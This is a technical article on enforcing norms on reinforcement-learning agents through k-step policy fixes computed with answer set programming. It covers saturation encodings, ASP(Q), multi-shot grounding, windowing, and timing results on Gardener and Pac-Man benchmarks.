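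Kasenberg and Scheutz focus mainly on conflicts between norms. They write each norm as a formula of linear temporal logic with a weight. At every step, the agent may suspend any of its norms, and each suspension incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The method searches for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, counting later penalties slightly less. In another scenario, the cleaning robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. The robot suspends its duty to clean for those steps, for a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, and so avoids damage that would carry a penalty of 200.

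The search happens once, before the agent acts, and ignores any policy the agent may have learned. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a separate reward-maximising algorithm could choose among the actions that remain optimal for the norms. Their method assumes complete knowledge of the transition probabilities, which they admit is rare in practice, and it takes time and memory exponential in the number of norms. A new norm also requires a new search, which is a serious drawback for an operator who wants to add one while the agent is running. *Follow the STARs* (2025), a paper on shields for learned policies, makes the same criticism more generally of methods that build the specification into the policy.

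In return, the new policy takes distant violations into account. Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is debatable whether later violations should count for less, and point out that a finite horizon would be similarly short-sighted. With their discount of 0.99 per step, a violation 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. A k-policy fix with k = 6 ignores a violation at the seventh step until the agent has moved and planned again.

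## Computing the correction with an answer set solver

To find a k-policy fix, Adam and Eiter write the search as an answer set program whose answer sets are candidate plans. They then use the solver clingo to pick the best plan.

### From observation to action

Adam and Eiter send the agent's observations to the answer set program as well as to the policy. A single decision then takes five steps:

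1. The agent observes the current state. In Gardener, this consists of its own cell and the cells with walls, plants and frogs.
2. The policy ranks the actions instead of choosing one.
3. The software around the solver adds the state and the ranking to the program.
4. The solver returns a plan of k actions.
5. The agent executes the first action and drops the rest of the plan, and the cycle starts again.

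In the normative supervisor, the rules remove actions and the policy chooses from those that remain. Here the solver chooses the action, and the policy only supplies preferences. The solver can therefore pick the policy's third-ranked action if the first two would lead to a violation two steps later.

A policy fix responds to a violation. Adam and Eiter assume in all their scenarios that a violation has already happened, so the planner runs from the first move.

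The program has a generating part, which guesses a plan and works out where it takes the agent, and a checking part, which tests the plan against everything the environment might do. If only the agent moves, as on a Gardener board without frogs, the generating part is enough.

### Generating the plans

Take an invented board of 3 by 3 cells, with the agent (A) in the bottom left corner, the target (T) in the top right corner and two plants (P) in the middle row:

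```
.  .  T
P  P  .
A  .  .
```

Columns run from left to right and rows from top to bottom, so the agent starts in column 1, row 3. Apart from these facts, the program below closely follows Adam and Eiter's generating part:

```
plant(1,2).  plant(2,2).                % column, row
player(0,1,3).                          % time, column, row
p_n(T) | p_s(T) | p_w(T) | p_e(T) :- T = 1..k.
player(T,C,R-1) :- player(T-1,C,R), p_n(T).
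player(T,C-1,R) :- player(T-1,C,R), p_w(T).

% likewise for south and east
:- player(T,C,R), wall(C,R).
:~ player(T,C,R), plant(C,R). [1@2]
#maximize { S@1,T : reward(S,A,T) }.
```

The first two lines are facts. The agent's position has a time argument, with 0 for the present, but the plants' positions have none because plants do not move.

The disjunctive rule guesses an action for each step from 1 to k. As in the six-line program, minimality limits each answer set to one action per step. The transition rules then compute where the agent ends up. For example, if it is in column C at time T−1 and goes west at time T, it is in column C−1 afterwards. The hard constraint removes plans that run into a wall or the edge of the board.

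The weak constraint gives a penalty of 1 at level 2 if the agent steps on a plant. The last line represents the policy's preferences at level 1. An atom `reward(S,A,T)` means that the agent takes action A at time T and earns a score of S, and the solver maximises the sum of these scores. As before, level 1 only breaks ties.

The published excerpt leaves out the rule that derives `reward`. For the calculation below, suppose that the first choice in a cell scores 3, the second 2, the third 1 and the last 0, and that the Q-table ranks the moves as follows:

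| Cell | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottom left (start) | north | east | south | west |
| middle left | east | north | west | south |
| bottom middle | north | east | south | west |

With k = 2, there are 4 × 4 = 16 sequences of actions. Ten of them leave the board, and the other six are the candidates:

| Plan | Plants killed | Cost at level 2 | Score at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
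| north, east | 2 | 1 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| north, north | 1 | 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| east, north | 1 | 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| east, east | 0 | 0 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| north, south | 1 | 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| east, west | 0 | 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

On its own, the policy would follow the first plan and kill both plants. Only two plans have no penalty at level 2, and "east, east" has the higher score. The agent goes east, observes its new cell and plans again.

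### How often a penalty counts

The first plan in the table kills two plants but has a cost of only 1. *2-ASP(Q) programs with weak constraints* (Cuteri, Mazzotta and Ricca, 2026) defines the cost of an answer set as a sum over the *set* of triples of weight, level and label for which some weak constraint applies. Both plants give the same triple, so clingo counts it only once, as it would with Hatschka and colleagues' norms.

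On the board above, this makes no difference, because there is a plan that kills nothing. But suppose there are two more plants, one in the top left corner and one in the bottom middle cell. Every plan then kills at least one plant, and all six get a penalty of 1 at level 2. The agent therefore chooses by score and sets out on "north, east", which kills two. If the penalty is written as `[1@2,T]`, each step counts separately. "East, east" then gets a penalty of 1 and "north, east" a penalty of 2, so the agent goes east and reaches the target having killed one plant.

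Adam and Eiter say the penalty applies whenever the agent is on a cell with a plant, so the label is probably missing only from the excerpt. Their tests also penalize early violations more than late ones, and penalties with different weights count separately even without a label. The line for the preferences does have the label T. Without it, two first choices in a row would score 3 instead of 6.

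### What the scores can express

The policy's ranking gives the order of the choices but not the distances between them, and someone has to turn it into numbers. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two second choices are better than a first choice and a last one (4 against 3). With scores of 9, 3, 1 and 0, they are worse (6 against 9). Both sets of scores agree with the ranking, so the ranking can't be used to decide which is right.

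For their tests, Adam and Eiter adjusted the scores in two ways. They gave early steps more weight than late ones, which discourages the agent from departing from its policy right away. In the table above, "north, north" and "east, north" both score 5. If the first step counts double, they score 8 and 7, so the plan that begins with the policy's first choice scores higher. Following the policy also earns more in a cell the agent has already visited, which is one of their measures against walking in circles.

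In their tests, they also used the utility-based variant of the policy fix, which weighs penalties against rewards. One can express this in the program by moving both to the same level.

The scores for later steps need a ranking for cells that the agent has not reached yet. In Gardener, one ranking per cell is enough, because the Q-values don't depend on the frogs. In Pac-Man, the best move depends on where the ghosts are, which is unknown two steps ahead. Adam and Eiter write only that the action reward in Pac-Man "is based on policy preference". A ranking that varied with the ghosts' future positions would also break a restriction on their generating part. The constraints in that part, including the weak ones, may refer only to things that do not depend on chance, because of how the checking part works.

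### Why an ordinary constraint is not enough

Now take a board without plants, with a wall (#) in the top middle cell and a frog (F) on the target:

```
.  #  F
.  .  .
A  .  .
```

It seems natural to describe the frog's hops by a disjunctive rule like the one for the agent, and to add a constraint against meetings:

```
:- player(T,C,R), frog(T,C,R).
```

The solver would then guess the frog's hops together with the agent's moves. It could return an answer set in which the agent moves north and then east, to the centre, while the frog hops south and back north. This answer set contains no violation, but the real frog might hop south and then west, which would also take it to the centre. As Adam and Eiter explain, such a program determines whether the agent *can* get through without a violation. The planner, however, has to determine whether a violation is impossible.

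Answer set programming can express this "for all" with a technique called saturation. In *Inconsistency in Answer Set Programs and Extensions*, Redl (2018) traces it to a proof by Eiter and Gottlob (1995) about the complexity of programs with disjunctive rules, which have several atoms in the head. Others later turned the proof into a programming technique. As Redl describes it, the program guesses a case, checks whether the case has the desired property, and, if so, makes all the guessed atoms true at once. His example is a program that determines whether a network of nodes *cannot* be coloured with three colours so that neighbours differ. Without disjunctive rules, no program of reasonable size can have an answer set exactly when a property like this holds in all cases, unless the complexity classes NP and coNP coincide, which most theorists doubt.

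### Saturation, rule by rule

For the board with the frog, the checking part looks like this:

```
frog(0,3,1).  wall(2,1).
f_n(T) | f_s(T) | f_w(T) | f_e(T) :- T = 1..k.
frog(T,C-1,R) :- frog(T-1,C,R), f_w(T).

% likewise for the other hops
ok(0).
ok(T) :- ok(T-1), player(T,C,R), frog(T,C1,R1), C1 != C.
ok(T) :- ok(T-1), player(T,C,R), frog(T,C1,R1), R1 != R.

sat :- ok(k).
sat :- frog(T,C,R), wall(C,R).
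f_n(T) :- sat, T = 1..k.                % likewise for f_s, f_w and f_e
:- not sat.
```

The first block guesses the frog's hops and computes its positions. In the second block, `ok(T)` means that the agent and the frog have not met by time T. They are in different cells if their columns or their rows differ, so there are two rules.

The atom `sat` means that the guessed hops are no threat to the plan. The program derives it if `ok(k)` holds, meaning that the agent and the frog never meet, or if the frog has hopped into a wall, which is impossible. Once `sat` is true, the next rules make *every* hop true at every step. The frog then moves in all four directions at once, and the transition rules put it in every cell that any sequence of hops could reach. This is the saturated set, and each plan has exactly one. The final constraint rejects every candidate without `sat`, so only saturated sets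 can become answer sets.

A saturated set is an answer set only if it is minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it satisfies all the rules whose bodies are true in the saturated set. A smaller set for the same plan cannot contain `sat`, because `sat` would bring back all the hops, so it must consist of hops that are possible for a frog and lead to a meeting with the agent. If such hops exist, the saturated set is not minimal and the plan has no answer set. Otherwise, the saturated set is an answer set and the solver may return the plan.

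The smaller set doesn't have to satisfy the constraint `:- not sat` in this comparison, because `sat` is true in the saturated set and the constraint's body is therefore false there.

### One plan passes, one fails

With k = 2, the frog has 16 possible sequences of hops. It hits the wall or leaves the board in 13 of them, so three remain. The table compares "north, north", which takes the frog to the top left corner, with "north, east", which takes it to the centre.

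| Frog's hops | Frog ends up | Agent goes north, north | Agent goes north, east |
|---|---|---|---|
| south, north | top right | `ok(2)`, so `sat` | `ok(2)`, so `sat` |
| south, south | bottom right | `ok(2)`, so `sat` | `ok(2)`, so `sat` |
| south, west | centre | `ok(2)`, so `sat` | no `ok(2)`, no `sat` |
| 13 others | in a wall or off the board | `sat` | `sat` |

For "north, north", every row leads to `sat`. No smaller set satisfies the rules, so the saturated set is an answer set and the plan passes.

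For "north, east", the third row is different. After the first step, the agent is in the middle left cell and the frog in the middle right cell, so `ok(1)` holds. After the second, both are in the centre, in the same column and row, so the program cannot derive `ok(2)` or `sat`. The set that contains the plan, these two hops and `ok(1)` satisfies all the relevant rules and is smaller than the saturated set, so the saturated set is not an answer set. The smaller set fails the final constraint because it has no `sat`. No answer set contains the plan, so the solver drops it, although 15 of the 16 sequences were fine.

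"East, north" and "east, east" fail for the same reason. "North, south" and "east, west" pass because they return the agent to its corner, which the frog cannot reach in two hops. Given the earlier scores, the solver picks "north, north".

### What the checking part must not contain

Saturation restricts how one can write the other rules. The only ordinary constraint Adam and Eiter allow in the checking part is `:- not sat`. If the program used `:- frog(T,C,R), wall(C,R).` instead of the rule that derives `sat`, it would reject every plan on this board, because in a saturated set the frog is also inside the wall. For the same reason, constraints in the generating part may not mention the frog.

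Redl points out that default negation is restricted too. One might want to replace the two rules for `ok` with a single rule that reads more naturally:

```
caught(T) :- player(T,C,R), frog(T,C,R).
ok(T) :- ok(T-1), not caught(T).
```

With this version, the plan "north, north" fails even though it is safe. In the saturated set, the frog has also hopped west twice, through the wall and into the top left corner, so `caught(2)` is true there. This makes the body of the rule for `ok(2)` false, so smaller sets don't have to satisfy the rule. A set in which the frog hops south and north, far from the agent, then doesn't need to contain `ok(2)` or `sat`, so the solver rejects the plan. A programmer unaware of this effect would see a planner that is too cautious near walls, and might look for the mistake in the wrong place.

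The rules for `ok` apply if *some* frog is in a different cell from the agent. If the same atom described two frogs, the solver could derive `ok(T)` from one frog in another cell while the agent steps on the other. Each frog therefore needs its own atoms and its own test.

### Penalties when no plan is safe

So far, the checking part accepts only strict fixes. If the frog starts in the centre of the board, it can meet the agent on the first step whichever way the agent goes. The program then has no answer set, so the agent gets no plan.

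In the generating part, a weak constraint solved this problem for plants. The corresponding constraint for the frog, `:~ player(T,C,R), frog(T,C,R). [1@3,T]`, doesn't work under saturation. Plans that could lead to a meeting still have no answer set, so they can't be penalized. Plans that pass may be penalized wrongly. For example, "north, north" is safe, but its saturated set contains a frog in the top left corner, so it would get a penalty of 1.

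Adam and Eiter use a template that puts the penalty elsewhere:

```
good(T) | bad(T) :- T = 1..k.           % give up on step T?
ok(T) :- bad(T).                        % then T needs no test
#minimize { 1@3,T : bad(T) }.           % but it costs 1
```

The solver chooses whether to label each step `good` or `bad`. A bad step counts as `ok` wherever the frog is, but adds a penalty of 1 at level 3. The saturation rules don't change these labels, so the number of bad steps is reliable. The plan "north, east" fails without a bad step because the agent and the frog may meet at time 2. With `bad(2)`, the program derives `ok(2)` for all hops, and the plan passes with a penalty of 1.

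As printed, however, the second rule lets the program excuse too much. It derives `ok(T)` from `bad(T)` alone, without requiring `ok(T-1)`, whereas the ordinary rules for `ok` require it. Suppose that k = 3 and that a plan may lead the agent onto one frog at the first step and onto another at the third. The solver can label only the last step bad:

| Version of the rule | Bad steps needed | `ok(1)` | `ok(2)` | `ok(3)` | Cost |
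|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ok(T) :- bad(T).` | 3 | not derived | not derived | derived | 1 |
| `ok(T) :- bad(T), ok(T-1).` | 1 and 3 | derived | derived | derived | 2 |

`sat` depends only on `ok(k)`, so one bad label on the last step makes any plan fail `sat`. The penalty at level 3 is never more than 1, however many frogs the plan endangers.

On a board with a single frog, this does no harm. The agent can kill the frog at most once, so the worst case is 0 or 1, and the printed rule gives the right number. With several frogs, the program cannot distinguish a plan that endangers one of them from a plan that endangers five. Higher penalties for early violations would not help, because the solver would always put its one label on the last step, where the penalty is lowest. Adam and Eiter write that the template minimises the number of bad atoms over the plan, which suggests that they meant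 it to count higher than 1. The full programs used in their tests may well contain the stricter rule.

The stricter rule is not exact either, because it counts every step at which a meeting is possible. If a lone frog could meet the agent at step 2 or at step 3, the plan gets a penalty of 2, although the frog can die only once. The definition of a policy fix takes the worst case to be the highest total along a single trajectory, which is 1 here. For Gardener, one could attach the label to frogs instead of steps, so that the solver adds a penalty of 1 for each frog that its plan endangers. Frogs hop independently, so if each of three frogs could meet the agent, all three do in some trajectory. The number of endangered frogs therefore equals the worst-case total.

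The choice of level also matters. The template puts frogs at level 3 and plants at level 2, so a program that combined the two excerpts unchanged would make the agent trample any number of plants to avoid a remote danger to one frog. The norm in the example, an obligation not to kill, does not distinguish between plants and frogs, and putting both penalties at the same level would treat them alike.

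### Leaving saturation to the software

*Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) criticises saturation encodings because they are highly sophisticated and conflict with the intuitive reading of ordinary programs. It proposes epistemic logic programs, which can refer directly to what is true in every answer set, and applies them to conformant planning.

A less drastic remedy is to let software write the saturation rules. *How to build your own ASP-based system?!* (2020) does this in clingo for guess-and-check programs. Such a program is a pair of ordinary programs, P and Q, and its solutions are the answer sets of P for which Q has no answer set. In Gardener, P would guess the agent's plan and Q would search for hops that bring the frog to the agent. A plan is safe if Q finds none. Because Q is an ordinary program, its author can use constraints and default negation freely. A general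 encoding then turns the pair into a saturated program. *Towards Automated Integration of Guess and Check Programs in Answer Set Programming* describes an earlier translation and tests it on a classic conformant planning problem, in which an agent must dunk a suspicious package in a toilet without knowing whether the package contains an armed bomb. The merged program has many lines of code for a plan of two actions, but the translation generates them automatically.

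### Quantifiers over answer sets

Adam and Eiter suggest looking at ASP(Q), which extends answer set programming with quantifiers. A program with two quantifiers has the form ∃P₁ ∀P₂ : C. It has a solution if P₁ has an answer set such that every answer set of P₂, given that choice, satisfies the conditions in C. This matches the planner's question of whether there is a plan for which all hops are harmless.

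The original language had no compact way of expressing optimisation problems, according to Mazzotta, Ricca and Truszczynski (2024), in *Quantifying over Optimum Answer Sets*. That was a real obstacle for policy fixing, which minimises penalties and then maximises scores. They added weak constraints to ASP(Q). Some apply inside P₁ or P₂, and others, the global ones, rank the solutions of the whole program. With these, one could write the frog problem roughly as follows:

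```
exists   the agent's moves, and  { budget(0..k) } = 1.
forall   the frog's hops, and    :- frog(T,C,R), wall(C,R).
check    :- budget(B),
            #count { T : player(T,C,R), frog(T,C,R) } > B.
global   :~ budget(B). [B@3]
```

P₁ guesses a plan and a budget, which is the maximum number of meetings the plan may lead to. The check requires that no sequence of hops exceeds the budget, and the global constraint makes the budget as small as possible. This gives the lowest worst case over all plans, as the definition of a policy fix requires, without using good and bad steps. An ordinary constraint removes hops into a wall from the cases that the second quantifier covers, so they need no special treatment here. The budget has to be part of P₁ because global constraints may refer only to atoms of P₁ and so could not count the frog's meetings directly.

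Cuteri and colleagues showed that deciding whether such a program has a solution is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the same class as conformant planning with plans of polynomial length. Mazzotta and colleagues had placed the problem only between the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy. The quantifiers are easier to write than saturation and, by this measure, are therefore no harder to solve. Deciding whether an atom belongs to some *optimal* solution is complete for Δ₃ᵖ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with repeated calls to a solver for Σ₂ᵖ.

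Their solver, CASPER, works by collecting counterexamples. Applied to the board with one frog and a budget of 0, the method would go roughly like this:

1. Ignore the frog and take the plan with the highest score, "north, east".
2. Search for hops that defeat it. The solver finds "south, west".
3. Look for the best plan that survives these hops. "East, north" also ends in the centre and fails, so the solver takes "north, north".
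4. Search for hops that defeat the new plan. There are none, so the plan is optimal.

Two plans and one counterexample are enough, out of 16 sequences of hops. Cuteri and colleagues report good results on hard benchmarks from several fields, but the benchmarks didn't include policy fixing. Nobody seems to have published a policy fix computed with ASP(Q) yet, so we don't know whether CASPER could answer quickly enough for a moving agent.

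### Plans that react to what the agent sees

*Planning with Incomplete Information in Quantified Answer Set Programming* (Fandinno, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021) uses a different language with quantifiers that covers more kinds of planning. It puts the quantifiers on atoms rather than on answer sets, and translates the program into a quantified Boolean formula, for which fast solvers exist.

Their example is a cleaning robot with two rooms to sweep. If it doesn't know which rooms are dirty, there are four possible initial situations, and the plan "sweep, go to the next room, sweep" works in all of them. Now suppose that one of the rooms is occupied, that the robot must not sweep an occupied room, and that it doesn't know which one that is. No fixed sequence of actions works any more. Fandinno and colleagues offer two ways out:

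- The robot can plan under an assumption, for instance that the first room is the occupied one. The solver finds an assumption and a plan that works whenever the assumption is true.
- If the robot can look into a room, it can follow a conditional plan. It checks the first room and sweeps it if it is free. Otherwise it goes on and sweeps the second.

The second option addresses the weakness of fixed plans in Adam and Eiter's method. The agent in the corridor could plan to look where the frog is and then go round the other side of the wall. The program for this alternates between the two quantifiers at every step. However, reactive strategies have higher complexity, because conditional planning is PSPACE-complete even for plans of bounded length.

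The first option could replace the penalties for bad steps. If a planner finds no safe plan, it might return a plan that is safe unless the frog hops west first, which would give the operator more information than a penalty of 1.

In Fandinno and colleagues' planning problems, only the initial situation is uncertain, and each action has exactly one result. A frog that moves at random does not fit this directly, but one can treat the list of its future hops as an unknown part of the initial situation. Some of these lists are impossible because they lead into a wall. Fandinno and colleagues also have to handle impossible initial situations, and their solution is similar to Adam and Eiter's wall rule. A special atom marks such cases as irrelevant and switches off the remaining rules, so the plan automatically succeeds in them.

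### Recipes and telingo

Adam and Eiter also mention ASP recipes, which chain several answer set programs so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. A first program could list all plans and a second could check them for violations, and neither would need saturation. There could be too many plans, since four actions over six steps give 4,096 sequences before walls rule any out. If the first program listed the plans from best to worst, the second could stop at the first safe one, but in a dangerous state that plan might be far down the list.

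They also rejected telingo, a solver for temporal answer set programs. Telingo has time built in, so a program would not need an argument T in every atom. But it cannot derive facts about the past, which saturation requires. The program derives `sat` from `ok(k)`, which concerns the last step, and then has to make all the hops true from step 1 onwards.

This rules out telingo for boards with frogs, but not for boards with only plants, where the program needs no saturation. Adam and Eiter tried it on such deterministic instances and found no gain in speed. Telingo also lacks a Python interface and a way for the surrounding software to update a program between calls. They use both features to make the planner faster.

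## Making the solver fast enough to act

The planner normally has to return a new plan before every move. Before clingo can search for a plan, it has to ground the program by replacing the variables in its rules with constants. Adam and Eiter concentrate on grounding, a well-known bottleneck, and use three techniques that either reduce the number of ground rules or avoid producing them again.

### How one rule becomes a million

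One of the rules from the board with the frog compares the agent's column with the frog's:

```
ok(T) :- ok(T-1), player(T,C,R), frog(T,C1,R1), C1 != C.
```

The grounder writes out a copy of this rule for every combination of values that could make its body true. After one move, the agent and the frog can each be in four cells, which gives up to 16 copies. After T moves, each can be in (T+1)² cells, so step T needs up to (T+1)⁴ copies. For k = 6, the total is 16 + 81 + 256 + 625 + 1,296 + 2,401 = 4,675.

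That is manageable for one frog, but some boards in Adam and Eiter's tests have 250. Each frog needs its own copies, which makes more than a million copies of this rule and about as many of the rule that compares rows. An ordinary run of clingo would discard them all after the agent's first move and then produce a nearly identical set for the next plan.

Other planners have the same problem. *Diminution* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2025) reports that a planner for household robots based on answer set programming would usually fail with only a few hundred objects because grounding takes too long.

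### Grounding once

Multi-shot solving keeps the ground program in memory and changes only its inputs. Gebser, Kaminski and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-shot ASP solving with Clingo*, describe how this works. The directive `#external` declares input atoms, which are false until the surrounding software sets them to true. For Gardener, the declarations could look like this:

```
#external player(0,C,R) : cell(C,R).
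#external frog(0,C,R)   : cell(C,R).
```

When the agent goes east from column 1, row 3, the software sets `player(0,1,3)` to false and `player(0,2,3)` to true, and calls the solver again. Time 0 always stands for the present, so the same ground rules for steps 1 to k work for every new plan.

Gebser and colleagues demonstrate this with Ricochet Robots, a board game in which four robots slide across a 16 by 16 board. Their program grounds everything once, with 256 possible starting cells for each robot. In each round, the software sets one atom per robot and one for the goal.

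The disadvantage is that the grounder must cover every possible position because it no longer has the actual ones. On a 100 by 100 board, the agent and the frog can each be in any of 10,000 cells, so the rule above needs 100 million copies per time step. Grounding from known positions never needed more than 2,401. Multi-shot solving alone would therefore be impractical on large boards, so Adam and Eiter use the other two techniques to reduce the number of copies.

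Multi-shot solving also lets the solver keep some of what it learns. During a search, it records combinations of atoms that cannot occur together, called nogoods, and can reuse them in the next search. In tests by Gebser and colleagues, clingo had 3,000 seconds to find a shortest plan. When it started afresh for each plan length, it solved 22 of 38 Ricochet Robots problems and none of 45 Towers of Hanoi problems. With the best multi-shot settings, it solved all of them. However, successive searches in these tests differed only in plan length. In Gardener, the length stays the same and the starting position changes, so old nogoods may be less useful.

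The game Snake is closer to Gardener in this respect. A snake has to reach an apple on a grid without biting itself, and both are in new positions each round. Böhl, Ellmauthaler and Gaggl (2024), in *Winning Snake*, compared grounding afresh every round with four multi-shot versions:

| Grid | Grounding every round, seconds per game | Multi-shot versions, seconds per game |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0.159 | 0.059–0.066 |
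| 8 × 8 | 2.28 | 3.16–4.78 |
| 10 × 10 | 71.83 | 90.07–97.48 |
| 14 × 14 | 2,216 | 1,944–1,978 |
| 16 × 16 | 4,359 | 3,853–3,877 |

Böhl and colleagues conclude that grounding was not a bottleneck for their very compact program, and they attribute the advantage on the large grids to learned nogoods. Adam and Eiter's program has many more ground rules, so it probably gains more from grounding once, but they publish no timings without multi-shot solving to show how much.

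### Separating columns from rows

The rule for `ok` above compares only columns, but the atoms `player(T,C,R)` and `frog(T,C1,R1)` also contain rows. The grounder therefore repeats each comparison of two columns for every pair of rows. Adam and Eiter avoid this by splitting each position into two atoms:

```
ok(T) :- ok(T-1), p_col(T,C), f_col(T,C1), C1 != C.
ok(T) :- ok(T-1), p_row(T,R), f_row(T,R1), R1 != R.
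```

On a board with c columns and r rows, the original rule has (c·r)² copies per time step and the new rule for columns has c². On a 100 by 100 board, that is 100 million copies for the original rule and 10,000 for the new one. These counts ignore the condition `C1 != C`, which removes 1% of the copies in both cases. The new rule for rows adds another 10,000. Over six steps, the two original rules would have 1.2 billion copies and the two new ones have 120,000.

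Splitting works only for properties that are independent of each other. A move west changes the agent's column but not its row, so the transition rules are easy to adapt. Wall atoms must keep their row and column together. With 2,500 walls scattered over a 100 by 100 board, practically every column and every row contains one, so separate atoms for wall columns and wall rows would describe a board made entirely of wall. Splitting is another reason to give each frog its own atoms, since frogs at (1,5) and (4,2) would otherwise look the same as frogs at (1,2) and (4,5).

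A programmer has to find these opportunities by hand. *Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem* (2026) tests more general tools. Alpha grounds rules only as the search needs them, ProASP compiles selected rules into parts of the solver instead of grounding them, and Newground rewrites rules before grounding. Newground performs worse than ordinary grounding when rule bodies are small, so its users apply it only to selected rules. Adam and Eiter use none of these tools.

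### A window around the agent

Most of a large board doesn't affect the agent's next few moves. Adam and Eiter's third technique, windowing, describes only the cells within a radius r of the agent. (From here on, r means this radius, not the number of rows.) The input atoms can represent any window, and when the agent moves, the software updates them to match the new one.

If the window is a square, it has 2r + 1 cells on each side. The number of copies of the column rule per time step is then:

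| Area described | Cells | Copies with whole positions | Copies with separate columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole board, 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| window with r = 5, 11 × 11 | 121 | 14,641 | 121 |
| window with r = 3, 7 × 7 | 49 | 2,401 | 49 |

The numbers for the windows would be the same on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, so Adam and Eiter say that computation time stays nearly constant as boards grow, once the program is set up. They report Gardener timings only for 100 by 100 boards, so those timings don't show the effect.

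The policy's ranking makes up for some of what the window leaves out. Training covered the whole board, so the Q-table can still direct the agent to a target 80 cells away. But the Q-table contains nothing about plants and frogs, and the planner's input includes only those inside the window.

### Plans that outrun the window

According to Adam and Eiter, the state beyond the window does not matter in Gardener for the next r/2 steps. The divisor is two because frogs also move. Suppose r = 3 and a frog is four cells away, just outside the window. If the agent and the frog move towards each other, they are two cells apart after one step and in the same cell after two, so the planner can rule out a meeting with an unseen frog only for the first step. With r = 5, it can do so for the first two.

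Of the eight combinations of r and k that Adam and Eiter tested, only k = 1 with either radius and k = 2 with r = 5 stay within this limit on boards with frogs. The other five exceed it, and r = 3 with k = 6 does so by a wide margin. In those five, a strict k-policy fix no longer guarantees k steps without a violation.

Plants don't move, so on boards without frogs the window is enough for r steps instead of r/2. With r = 3 and k = 6, the last three steps may still cross cells the program has no information about. This is consistent with Adam and Eiter's results, where lengthening the horizon from 4 to 6 steps saved more plants with r = 5 but not with r = 3.

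The agent normally executes only the first step of each plan, so it does not commit to the unreliable part, but the later steps still affect which first step the planner chooses. For example, if a route inside the window has one plant on it and another route leads out of the window into a field of plants, the second looks better until the agent gets closer.

Yang and colleagues make this problem precise by studying programs that the grounder instantiates with only some of the available constants. They call a selection of constants *admissible* if every answer set of the reduced program is part of some answer set of the full program. One of their examples is again colouring a network with three colours. If the selection omits a node, the node's three neighbours may use up all three colours, and the partial colouring can't be completed. A window can fail in the same way, because a plan may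 pass the check inside the window although a frog outside it could reach the agent in time. On five benchmarks, well-chosen selections reduced grounding time by up to 70% on average, so the idea is useful when one can show that the selection omits nothing important.

### Timings on the large boards

Adam and Eiter ran their tests on a Linux server with 256 GB of memory and two Intel Xeon E5-2650 v4 processors, each with 12 cores at 2.2 GHz. They used clingo 5.7.1, with the rest of the software in Python. Each 100 by 100 board had 2,500 walls, plus either 1,000 plants and no frogs or 250 plants and 250 frogs. The table gives the average time per step and the start-up time in milliseconds, with a new plan at every step.

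| Setting | No frogs: per step | No frogs: start-up | Frogs: per step | Frogs: start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 3, k = 1 | 179 | 180 | 284 | 359 |
| r = 3, k = 2 | 182 | 196 | 297 | 505 |
| r = 3, k = 4 | 198 | 256 | 469 | 1,360 |
| r = 3, k = 6 | 283 | 414 | 1,438 | 3,545 |
| r = 5, k = 1 | 268 | 258 | 424 | 954 |
| r = 5, k = 2 | 270 | 266 | 508 | 2,312 |
| r = 5, k = 4 | 283 | 333 | 1,424 | 12,592 |
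| r = 5, k = 6 | 411 | 572 | 6,528 | 54,842 |

Without frogs, lengthening the horizon barely slows the solver. With r = 3, going from one step to four adds only 19 ms, although the number of action sequences rises from 4 to 256. Comparing four moves can hardly take 179 ms, so most of that time must go to something other than the search, perhaps updating the input atoms. Start-up also takes about as long as an ordinary step when k = 1, which suggests that grounding is fast in this case and doing it only once saves little time.

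When there are frogs, the planner has to check each plan against everything the frogs might do, and the time rises much faster. With r = 5, going from k = 1 to k = 6 multiplies the time per step by about 15 and the start-up time by 57. A larger window also tends to contain more frogs. At the density of these boards, a square window contains about one frog on average with r = 3 and about three with r = 5.

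Grounding can be slow even in a small window, as the 55-second start-up time for r = 5 and k = 6 shows. Without multi-shot solving, the agent might have to wait that long before every move. An operator could start the program in advance, but a new norm may require grounding again. For multi-shot solving, Gebser and colleagues require all the rules that define an atom to be in the same part of the program, as well as any rules that depend on each other in a circle. The saturation rules form such a circle, from `sat` to the frog's hops to `ok` and back to `sat`. A new norm about plants needs only a weak constraint, which the software can add to the running program. But a new norm about frogs changes the rules for `ok`, so the software would have to ground the whole checking part again, unless the programmer had foreseen the norm and included an input atom to switch it on.

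### Two steps from each plan

When the agent executes two steps of each plan before replanning, the average time per step halves on boards without frogs, for example from 411 to 203 ms with r = 5 and k = 6. With frogs, the average time for the same setting drops from 6,528 to 3,334 ms.

The savings are smaller for short horizons on boards with frogs. With r = 3 and k = 2, the time falls from 297 to 173 ms. Even the agent without a planner takes 47 ms per step on these boards, presumably because the software has to move 250 frogs. Subtracting those 47 ms leaves 250 and 126 ms, so the planning time itself falls by about half.

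Each plan still takes as long to compute, so an agent that needs 6.5 seconds per plan now waits that long before every other move instead of every move. To avoid the wait, it could compute the next plan while it carries out the current one. Clingo can solve in the background, and the surrounding software can interrupt it at any time. In Böhl and colleagues' Snake program, the solver stops after 60 seconds and the snake follows the best path found so far. A planner with a similar time limit would have an action ready whenever the solver had found at least one plan, although a better plan might exist.

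### Which settings could run in real time

In Pac-Man, the average planning time never exceeded 54 ms, even with r = 5 and k = 6, and it was much lower for short horizons. This allows about 18 decisions per second. The mazes have at most 28 by 27 cells and four ghosts, and are far smaller than the large Gardener boards.

For Gardener, the answer depends on how quickly the agent has to act:

| Time allowed per decision | Without frogs | With frogs |
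|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | r = 3 with k up to 4 | none |
| 500 ms | all settings | r = 3 with k up to 4; r = 5 with k = 1 |
| 1.5 s | all settings | all except r = 5 with k = 6 |

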